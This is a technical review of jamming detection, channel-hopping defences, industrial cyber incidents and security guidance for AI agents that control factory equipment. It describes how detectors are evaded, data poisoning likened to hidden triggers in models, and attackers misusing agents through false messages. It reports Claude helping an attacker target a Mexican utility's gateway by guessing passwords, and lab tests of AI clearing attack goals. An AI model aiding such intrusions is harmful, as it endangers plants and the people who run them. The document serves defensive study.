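Public datasets can make detection look easier than it is. All the jammed recordings in *WiFiSpectralJam* (2026) come from a shielded chamber, with the jammer 20 centimetres from the receiver and no Wi-Fi traffic between other devices. The labels record only whether the jammer was on, so they can't be used to train a detector to tell whether a link still works.

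### How CITADEL reads a radio link

Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *CITADEL*, used channel state information, which Wi-Fi receivers already estimate in order to decode packets. Wi-Fi divides its signal among many narrow frequencies, called subcarriers. For each subcarrier k at time t, the receiver estimates

H(k, t) = |H(k, t)| · e^(jφ(k, t)),

where |H| describes how the path through the room changed the signal's strength and φ how it shifted the wave's phase. Signal strength alone is a single number per packet and can't show which frequencies a jammer disturbed. CITADEL records strength and phase for 52 subcarriers over 32 packets, or 3,328 numbers per window.

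The first stage is a neural network with only 1,362 parameters that runs on the sensor and flags suspicious windows for the next stage. In the main test, it flagged every window from the known attacks. It also flagged 8.6% of normal windows, mostly from periods when people were moving about.

The second stage runs on a small computer with a graphics processor. A classifier sorts each suspicious window into normal, constant, sweeping or pulsed. Three anomaly signals then test whether the window resembles anything in the training data:

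- **Reconstruction.** Generative models rebuild the window as a more familiar one, and the classifier judges both versions. If p and q are its probabilities before and after, the signal is Σ p · log(p/q). An unfamiliar window changes a lot when rebuilt, so its probabilities shift.
- **Energy.** This is −log Σ exp(z/T), where z is the classifier's raw score for each class and T a constant. It is high when no class has a high score.
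- **Distance.** This measures how far the window lies from the centre of the nearest known class, taking into account how widely the classes normally spread.

CITADEL scales each of its three signals to a value between 0 and 1 and averages them. The reconstruction signal alone flagged 94.1% of windows from unseen attacks, compared with 57.2% for distance and 8.4% for energy. Combining all three raised the detection rate to 97.1% and reduced the share of known attacks that the system mistook for new ones from 9.2% to 6.6%.

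### What CITADEL detected

Bouferroum and colleagues tested the system in a laboratory set up to imitate a factory floor. Five Wi-Fi microcontrollers acted as sensors in a room of 4 by 5 metres, with the access point 15 metres away and a single model of software-controlled radio as the jammer. The researchers trained the system on 18 attack scenarios, which combined constant, sweeping and pulsed timing with two waveforms and three power levels. They kept another 15 scenarios, with new timing or new waveforms, out of training.

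CITADEL detected 100% of windows from the known attacks, with an overall false positive rate of 0.4%. In unseen scenarios, it recognised 97.1% of windows as something new. This figure understates how often it would raise an alarm, because it mistook most of the remaining windows for a known type of jamming, which would still trigger one. Averaged over the 15 scenarios, it classified about 0.3% of windows as normal. It performed worst on jamming in short bursts with a triangular waveform, missing 5% of windows.

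However, none of the 33 scenarios included a reactive jammer. CITADEL also samples the channel only about four times a second, and Bouferroum and colleagues warn that it may miss bursts shorter than 100 milliseconds.

Processing a suspicious window took 14.2 milliseconds when both stages ran on the graphics computer. On the sensor's own processor, the first stage took 9.4 milliseconds instead of 1.1. That version used a stricter threshold and missed about 0.5% of attack windows, so the 100% result doesn't apply to it. Collecting the data takes much longer than processing it. A window of 32 packets covers 8 seconds at CITADEL's sampling rate, but the oven's thermometer would take 8 minutes to fill one.

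CITADEL evaluates a new window every 250 milliseconds, or 345,600 windows per sensor a day. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, it would flag about 1,380 of them on a day without attacks. Neighbouring windows share 31 of their 32 packets, so one disturbance could cause many of these alarms. Evaluating only windows that don't overlap would reduce the daily total to 10,800 windows and about 43 false alarms per sensor. A plant with 100 sensors would still have about 4,300 false alarms a day, so operators would need to group alarms or act only on those that persist.

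The 0.4% figure is based on little data. Bouferroum and colleagues collected 264,014 normal windows and reserved 15% for the final test. At 250 milliseconds each, the test windows amount to less than three hours of recording from one sensor. The researchers acknowledge that metal surfaces, other networks and shift changes could alter the results in a factory, and that each new site would need its own calibration.

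### Attempts to evade it

The researchers also tried to disguise jammed windows as normal by altering the recorded measurements slightly. With changes of up to 1 dB in strength and 10 degrees in phase per subcarrier, even an attacker who knew every parameter fooled the whole system in at most 0.57% of windows.

Attackers who didn't know the parameters sometimes did better than those who did. One that repeatedly tested whether its changes worked evaded detection in 11.7% of windows in the hardest burst scenario. Magmaw, a published attack generator, evaded detection in 4.2% of windows on average at half the maximum change, but in 16.3% for sweeping jamming. At the maximum change, its evasion rate for sweeping jamming rose to 57.9%.

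Bouferroum and colleagues argue that these cases are not a security breach, because they mostly fooled the first stage, and the second would have recognised the attack. But the second stage examines only the windows that the first passes on. They add that an attack too faint for the first stage would also be too weak to harm the link, but they did not measure packet delivery to test this. All the disguises were digital changes to recorded data, and an attacker would find them harder to produce by radio.

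For comparison, the team rebuilt four earlier jamming detectors and four methods from image recognition, and trained them on the same data:

| Detector | Known attacks detected | Unseen attacks detected | False positive rate | Evasion with Magmaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITADEL | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| JamShield | 99.1% | 44.8% | 0.1% | 92.3% |
| HussainEdge | 99.9% | 55.9% | 5.8% | 48.4% |
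| JADE | 64.0% | 82.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| BloodHound+ | 35.9% | 26.4% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| Image-recognition methods | 5–47% | 2–50% | 10–24% | 42–97% |

The comparison favours CITADEL because some of the other methods were designed for different kinds of measurement. JamShield, for example, normally uses packet statistics as well as signal strength. On known attacks, JamShield came close to CITADEL and had fewer false positives, so CITADEL's main advantage is against new and disguised attacks.

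The evaluation excludes jamming strong enough to destroy the link, on the grounds that losing the link reveals the attack. That is reasonable for detection, although a dead battery could also cause a lost link. Strong jamming would also block the suspicious windows that sensors send to the second stage by Wi-Fi. The team also assumed that the attacker does not tamper with sensors or forge channel measurements. When they separately considered an attacker who controlled the gateway between the two stages, replaying old measurements evaded detection 93.7% of the time. They recommend authenticating the connection and marking each window so that the second stage can reject old ones.

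Simulations can't easily replace such experiments. *CSI Simulation* (2026) used similar hardware in two rooms and found that adding random noise to clean channel data reproduced real jamming poorly. A model that rescaled the data came closer, with an error in signal strength of 0.82 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.09 for added noise. *Spectrum Anomaly Detection in OFDMA Systems* (2026) simulates radio paths through a 40 by 40 metre factory hall in much more detail, but its results still come from a simulation.

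### Changing channels

Channel hopping spreads packets over several frequencies. WirelessHART has up to 16 channels, and a pair of devices calculates which to use from

channel = A[(slot number + offset) mod n],

where A is a shared list of the n active channels. If a jammer blocks four of 16 channels, a quarter of attempts fail. Three attempts on randomly chosen channels would all fail only about 1.6% of the time, though each retry adds delay.

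This rule repeats, so an attacker who recognises the pattern can predict the next channel. With four active channels, for example, a link returns to the same channel every four slots. *Jamming-Resilient Channel Hopping for WirelessHART Networks* (Permatasari, Saifullah and Zhang, 2025) describes a method that switches between two channel lists and varies the starting point within each. In tests on 16 devices and in larger simulations, this made it much harder for a jammer to predict the channel. The devices also need no extra messages to stay coordinated.

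Another approach is to avoid bad channels. In *Adaptive Channel Hopping for IEEE 802.15.4 TSCH-Based Networks* (Taheri Javan, Sabaei and Hakami, 2026), each device learns which channels deliver its packets, giving older results less weight. Suppose a channel delivered 90 packets and then lost ten in a row. Its plain average is still 90%. If each result counts for 20% less than the one after it, the estimate drops to about 11%, and the device moves away from that channel. In simulations with changing interference, the method delivered more packets with less delay than ordinary hopping. A small hardware test used a Bluetooth device to create interference, mainly to check the method's memory use.

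A jammer can adapt too, unlike a Bluetooth device. Each channel that devices abandon leaves fewer to hop between, which makes ordinary hopping more predictable. A plant would therefore do well to combine learned channel selection with randomised hopping. *QF-MAC* (2022) tested local, adaptive hopping against a modelled jammer that attacked the two busiest channels. Delays stayed below one second, compared with much longer ones under fixed hopping. A one-second delay would be fine for the oven but too long for stopping a bottle under a nozzle.

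Other learning systems also adjust how a device transmits. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that adjusts power, modulation and channel against a reactive jammer, and performs better when it has several channels to choose from. *Achieving Hiding and Smart Anti-Jamming Communication* (2025) describes one that chooses the frequency and the degree of spreading, partly to keep a moving reactive jammer from noticing the transmission. Both papers' results come from simulation.

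### Spreading, aiming and duplicating the signal

Spread spectrum distributes a signal over a much wider band than its data needs, using a code shared with the receiver. When the receiver recombines the signal, interference that doesn't match the code stays spread out. Spreading by a factor of 100 can improve the ratio by up to 20 dB. In the oven example, the full 20 dB would raise the ratio from −0.5 dB to 19.5 dB, well above the 6 dB the gateway needs. Spreading requires a lower data rate or a wider band, and a strong enough jammer can still block the signal. LoRa uses a form of spread spectrum, yet it failed against a jamming signal only twice as strong as its own.

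Directional antennas receive signals more strongly from one direction than from others. If the gateway's antenna faced the oven and received 15 dB less from the direction of the fence, the ratio would again rise above 6 dB. This works best for fixed equipment. A jammer's signal may still reach the antenna by reflecting off metal machines, or the jammer may stand in line with the oven. Attackers can also use directional antennas, as with the directed jammer in SWICS, the simulated bottling plant.

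For duplicate links, there is good hardware data from ordinary conditions. *Performance Evaluation of Parallel Wi-Fi Redundancy with Deferral Techniques* recorded two Wi-Fi links for over 26 days in a crowded radio band and then calculated how they would have performed together:

| Arrangement | Packets lost out of 4.5 million | Delay that 99.9% of packets stayed within | Longest delay | Transmissions per packet |
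|---|---|---|---|---|
| First link alone | 7 | 17.4 ms | 216 ms | 1.02 |
| Second link alone | 1 | 17.0 ms | 444 ms | 1.02 |
| Both at once | 0 | 4.7 ms | 34 ms | 2.04 |
| Second link only if the first is slow | 0 | 4.9 ms | 34 ms | 1.23 |

In the last arrangement, the second link waited 0.35 milliseconds and transmitted only if no acknowledgement had arrived. This gave almost the same protection with far fewer transmissions. But the tests included no jammer, the devices were only about three metres from their access points, and both links used the 2.4 GHz band. Panitsas and colleagues' jammers, which covered all three of that band's non-overlapping channels at once, could have disrupted both links.

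Putting the second link in the 5 GHz band would force the attacker to jam both bands. *Experimental Evaluation of Seamless Redundancy Applied to Industrial Wi-Fi Networks* (2022) notes that ordinary dual-band equipment already contains the two radios needed. If the equipment doesn't move, one of the two paths can be a cable. *Improving Effectiveness of Seamless Redundancy in Real Industrial Wi-Fi Networks* (2022) cites a scheme for electrical substations that does this. None of these measures appears to have been tested against a jammer in a working factory, so it is unknown which would deliver the most data there.

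### What an agent should do with an alarm

An agent can tell from the time stamp that its last reading is old, even without a jamming detector. Software can mark such a reading as stale before it reaches the language model. A jamming alarm adds a likely cause, and it may come while some readings are still arriving. The agent shouldn't discard those, because an authenticated, recent reading remains valid during jamming, and discarding it would add to the data loss the attacker wants.

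The software should also widen the uncertainty as a reading ages. Suppose the oven's thermometer is accurate to 1 °C and the temperature can change by at most 3 °C a minute. After a minutes, the true temperature lies within

1 + 3a °C

of the last reading. If the coating tolerates an error of 5 °C, the reading becomes too uncertain after 80 seconds, or about five missed readings. From then on, the write path could reject any target change based on it. If the gap lasts longer, the agent should hand over to the PLC with the target from the batch's recipe, or to an operator.

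The alarm alone should trigger only mild restrictions. If each of CITADEL's 43 false alarms a day stopped the agent from changing the target for ten minutes, and the alarms came at random, the agent would be blocked for about a quarter of the day. The plant could block changes only if readings are also missing or the alarm persists. Until then, the agent would check the wired sensor before each change.

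No published experiment appears to have tested any of these responses with a language-model agent. Bouferroum and colleagues' test stopped at the alarm, and the jamming tests in SWICS and CoFacS involved no such agent. The nearest evidence is Chen and colleagues' simulation of customer service, in which false timeouts sharply reduced the share of completed tasks. This suggests that agents can handle missing answers badly, but a customer-service agent has no PLC that can take over from it. Researchers could test the responses directly by jamming a model oven's thermometer, with and without passing the alarm to the agent, and counting the spoiled batches and unnecessary stops.

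## What incidents in working plants and official guidance show

Published records of attacks on working plants show what attackers have reached and what they did there, though they can't replace the missing experiments with factory agents. In 2025 and 2026, attackers destroyed refrigeration machinery, falsified operators' screens and stopped production. None of the accounts below describes an AI agent as the target. That doesn't prove that nobody has poisoned, flooded or jammed one, because the accounts come from a few agencies, security firms and reporters, most cover only a few months, and victims rarely reveal which software made a plant's decisions.

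### Destroyed compressors at an Israeli food producer

In May 2026, temperatures rose in the cold rooms and freezers of an Israeli food producer. The refrigeration engineers expected a mechanical fault but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* describes the case using findings from Profero, the security firm that handled the response. The plant had two carbon dioxide refrigeration systems. On the older one, the attacker changed only setpoints, protection thresholds and alarm limits, and the engineers restored it the same night.

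On the newer system, the attacker also erased the configuration that assigns each controller input to a sensor and each output to a compressor, valve or fan. The engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel to rebuild it. The attacker had also switched the valves to manual and left them open. *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the security company's industrial team, explains that liquid carbon dioxide then entered the compressors. Three compressors were destroyed, and the relief valves vented the gas to the atmosphere. The replacements did not match the originals, so reworking and refilling the system took most of a week. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes two cases, whereas Cooling Post describes two systems at one plant. Profero attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a persona it believes the Iranian state directs.

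Rising temperatures alerted the staff, and neither account mentions falsified readings, which could have delayed the discovery. The attacker denied service by leaving the controller unable to interpret its sensors and changing a password to lock the operators out, rather than by flooding the system with traffic. Food & Drink Business reports that the security firm Claroty found flaws in two widely used refrigeration controllers that would have let an attacker manipulate the cooling while the system reported normal temperatures. The manufacturers have since fixed the flaws, and the report does not connect them to the Israeli attack.

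The oven's write path would not have stopped this attacker, because it limits only what the agent can send. Someone who reaches the PLC directly can change both the target and any limits stored beside it. Safety devices can also give only narrow protection. Here, the relief valves released the pressure but could not protect the compressors.

The attacker used ordinary settings, knowing what they would do to a refrigeration system, and no malware ran on the controllers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that this knowledge is scarce, and contrasts the case with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants that deleted itself because of an error in its own code. An attacker who gained control of an agent that understands a plant could get some of the missing knowledge from the agent.

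### False values on screens and in simulations

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory issued in April and updated in July, describes attacks on internet-connected PLCs in US government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The attackers tampered with the PLCs' project files and falsified the data on operators' displays. In a few cases, this disrupted operations and cost the victims money. According to the security firm IOActive (2026), the attackers also changed one victim's control program to disable its safety shutdown and alarms.

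Whether such an attack would mislead an agent depends on where the attacker changes the values. If the false values are in the PLC or the supervisory database, an agent that reads from there receives them. If only the screen display is false, the agent might still receive the correct values, but an operator comparing its advice with the screen would think the agent was wrong.

In a simpler case, US petrol stations had fuel tank gauges that were accessible online without a password, and attackers made them display incorrect levels, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity Q2 2026* (2026). Officials reported no physical damage. They suspect hackers linked to Iran, but may never be certain because the intruders left so little evidence. An agent that ordered fuel based on these readings could have let a tank run dry even if it was working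 correctly.

The best-known case of replayed sensor data is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. It sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while showing operators recordings of normal operation. Such a replay works best on a steady process, as the theory of replay detection predicts.

The incident in these records most similar to data poisoning involves fast16, malware from 2005 that researchers identified only recently. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's review of the quarter's attacks, it altered the results of engineering simulations. One of its mechanisms acted only in simulations of explosions and compression at very high densities, so most other calculations would have looked normal, much as a model with a hidden trigger passes ordinary tests. The malware appears to have been used in practice. It targeted engineers' software, not an AI agent, but a controller trained on a corrupted simulator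 would learn the simulator's errors.

### Stopped factories and a forged radio alarm

Denial of service is common in the incident records, but it usually comes from ransomware (software that locks a victim's data for money) or from an emergency shutdown, rather than from flooding. These are some of the incidents that Kaspersky ICS CERT describes in its overview:

| Place | What the attacker reached or targeted | Effect |
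|---|---|---|
| Water plant in Minot, North Dakota, March 2026 | Supervisory server | Staff worked manually for about 16 hours, and the water supply continued |
| Taiwan High Speed Rail, April 2026 | Train radio | A forged alarm stopped four trains for 48 minutes |
| Foxconn's North American factories, May 2026 | Company network | A Wisconsin factory sent workers home |
| Mackay Sugar, Australia, June 2026 | Office IT systems | Two mills stopped, and all three of the company's mills were running by 26 June |
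| Water plants in five Polish towns, 2025 | Control systems, in some cases | Attackers were able to alter equipment settings |
| Thermal power plant in Sweden, spring 2025 | Systems that control physical equipment | The plant's built-in protection stopped the attack |

Mackay Sugar's recovery resembles what the CoFacS experiment suggested about a production line that loses its supervisor. Two days after the company disclosed the attack, one mill was crushing cane again under manual control. But it could process only cane that farmers had already harvested, because the systems that organised deliveries were still down. A factory whose agents handle scheduling could run short of materials in the same way, even if every PLC kept working, and would need staff who can still schedule by hand.

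There is less evidence of flooding. Kaspersky ICS CERT's other review mentions attempts to disable selected devices that use Modbus, a common industrial protocol, but the underlying research did not assess the attempts' impact. The network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated read requests to 14,426 addresses between September and November 2025, according to Help Net Security. That is about 16 per address in three months, far too few to overload a PLC. Cato was more concerned about a single machine that tried to overwrite up to 122 stored values at a time.

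The Taiwanese incident involved radio but not jamming. A student intercepted and decoded the railway's radio settings, copied them to handheld radios and sent a valid emergency alarm. The settings had apparently not changed in 19 years. The railway found the cause when its logs showed that the alarm came from a radio not assigned for duty.

A jammer leaves no such entry. At Foxconn, an employee first reported Wi-Fi problems that turned out to be part of a wider network attack, but jamming could prompt the same report. Accidental interference is even less likely to appear in these records, because a plant would normally treat it as a maintenance problem. The lack of jamming cases here is therefore weak evidence of how often industrial radio links fail.

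### Attackers' use of AI

In the recent records, AI appears as a tool for attackers. In August 2026, US agencies issued the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). It warns that attackers are using AI to write scripts that pose as monitoring tools and can read and change a PLC's memory. Critical manufacturing is among the most targeted sectors, and the targeted models include controllers used for safety functions.

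The agencies call this an active threat, but they describe reconnaissance and preparation. Attackers searched for exposed PLCs and read and wrote blocks of stored data, possibly to test their tools. Denial of service is one of the scripts' purposes. The advisory lists stopped production, damaged equipment and injuries as possible consequences but doesn't describe a case of any of them. It also doesn't report falsified measurements, although access to a PLC's memory would make them possible.

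In an earlier attack on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, the attacker was looking for data to steal, according to Help Net Security. The language model Claude then identified an industrial gateway on the network as a valuable target. Claude tried to guess the passwords and failed, and the security firm Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes laboratory tests by the consultancy Booz Allen. The tests suggest that AI can cut the time an attacker needs to reach a plant's controls from days to minutes.

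### Why the public record is incomplete

An attack appears in a public record only if someone notices the problem, recognises it as an attack and publishes it. Victims usually notice and recognise ransomware because the attackers leave a message. False readings are meant to go unnoticed, and even when compressors were failing, the engineers in Israel first suspected a mechanical fault.

The public record can understate attacks that are harder to notice and recognise. In a hypothetical example, staff notice 95% of ransomware attacks and recognise all of those as attacks, but they notice only 30% of attacks that use false readings and recognise half of those. If victims publish 30% of the attacks they recognise, 28.5% of ransomware attacks become public, compared with 4.5% of false-reading attacks. Ransomware would then appear about six times as often in the public record, even if both kinds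 of attack were equally common. If there were 20 false-reading attacks on factory agents, there would be about a 40% chance that none became public.

Whether an incident becomes public also depends on the victim. Kaspersky ICS CERT counts 163 incidents that victims publicly confirmed in the second quarter of 2026. Some companies have to inform investors. West Pharmaceutical Services, for example, disclosed its attack in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A private manufacturer may have good reason to keep quiet and no such duty to disclose.

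Disclosure can also be slow. Sweden announced the 2025 attack on its power plant about a year later, without naming the plant. An attack on a factory agent this year might therefore not become public until 2027. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, on the attacks of 29 December 2025 against Polish energy sites, says that publicly reported attacks rarely affect physical equipment, which leaves open how many attacks go unreported.

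Automatic counts avoid some of these problems, but they measure blocked threats rather than incidents. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) gives the share of industrial computers on which security software blocked something malicious. That share was 5.42% for malicious scripts and phishing pages, and 0.16% for ransomware. These counts would miss a jammed radio link or a false note in a maintenance log.

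Judging how risky factory agents are would require knowing how many plants use them, and particularly how many let them act without approval, even if every attack were known. Incident records don't include these numbers, and announcements such as Midea's describe only individual plants.

### What agencies and standards recommend

The NSA advisory mostly recommends basic measures, such as listing all Siemens PLCs, installing security updates, taking the controllers off the internet, setting passwords and comparing the software on each device with a trusted copy. The US attacks support this advice, because the intruders used exposed devices. But a list of victims can't show how much each measure helps, since it leaves out the plants that attackers failed to enter.

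Some of the recommendations are harder to follow once an agent controls equipment. The advisory suggests unidirectional gateways, which let data flow only one way, for some connections to the historian. Both this and CISA's December 2025 advice to push data out of the plant work only if the agent has no write access.

The advisory also tells operators to watch for unscheduled changes, off-hours activity and connections that appear to come from a script rather than a person. An agent that adjusts an oven day and night would match that description. The plant could exempt the agent's connection from alarms for such activity, but an attacker who took over the agent would then be exempt as well.

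Joint guidance led by ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, addresses language-model agents directly, though it is mainly about office IT. It lists data poisoning and attacks that exhaust computing resources among the risks. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Taken strictly, this advice would rule out many agents that control machines. The oven agent might count as low-risk because, with its temperature limits, the worst likely result is a spoiled batch. The same limits could be too wide for a plant making medicines.

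The Australian-led guidance warns that an attacker with few permissions can misuse an agent that has more. The scheduling agent, for example, cannot write to the PLC, but a false message from it might lead the oven agent to do so. The guidance also warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up, a weakness the oven's write path avoids by checking every command.

Under IEC 62443, the international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, plants should group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between them, called conduits. The series also defines security levels by the skill and resources of the attacker a zone should withstand. In the oven example, the agent's server and the PLC would belong in separate zones, with the write path as the controlled connection. Applying the standard can restrict who sends commands through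 that connection, but a command from an authorised agent acting on a false log entry would still get through.

Tests support some of these measures better than others:

| Measure | Test evidence | What still depends on engineering judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the network | Separate hardware protected two 5G slices from a flood | Where to put the boundaries in a particular plant |
| Monitoring network traffic | Detectors often worked well on their own testbeds but poorly on other networks | Which alarms should block a device |
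| Checking an agent's commands | Checks with independent meters stopped most unsafe requests in a simulated power grid | Which instruments count as independent |
| Limiting the agent's range | Control theory covers bounded changes to a stable, linear loop | How wide the range may be |
| Taking PLCs off the internet | Incidents show that attackers use exposed devices, but don't measure the benefit | Which remote connections the plant really needs |
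| Human approval | ENEOS's operators reviewed a controller's advice for six months, but not under attack | Which changes need approval |
| Independent safety shutdown | None of the agent experiments tested one against an attack | Which dangers it must cover |

### Human approval and independent shutdowns

Human approval prevents an agent from acting on false data only if the person has better information than the agent. In the US attacks, the operators' screens showed false values. If the oven agent reads a forged 165 °C and asks to raise the target to 185 °C, an operator whose screen also shows 165 °C would probably agree. The request should therefore come with the wired sensor's reading, obtained without going through the agent.

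Approval also takes time. The oven agent's readings become too uncertain to use after 80 seconds, so an operator who answers after five minutes is approving a decision based on an outdated reading. The approval could expire when the reading does, so the agent must measure again before asking again.

An agent allowed to change the target every ten minutes could ask for approval 144 times a day, and operators who have approved hundreds of sensible changes may stop checking them carefully. The plant could allow small changes automatically and require approval only for larger ones. An attacker could then try to cause harm through many small changes, so the total change also needs a limit.

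An independent shutdown doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. CISA's guidance against letting language models make safety decisions is consistent with this approach, but keeping the agent out of the safety function isn't enough. Attackers disabled the shutdown at the US victim, where the safety function was in a program they could change. The oven's 220 °C cut-out should therefore have its own temperature sensor and its own way to switch off the heaters, and nobody should be able to change its limit over the network.
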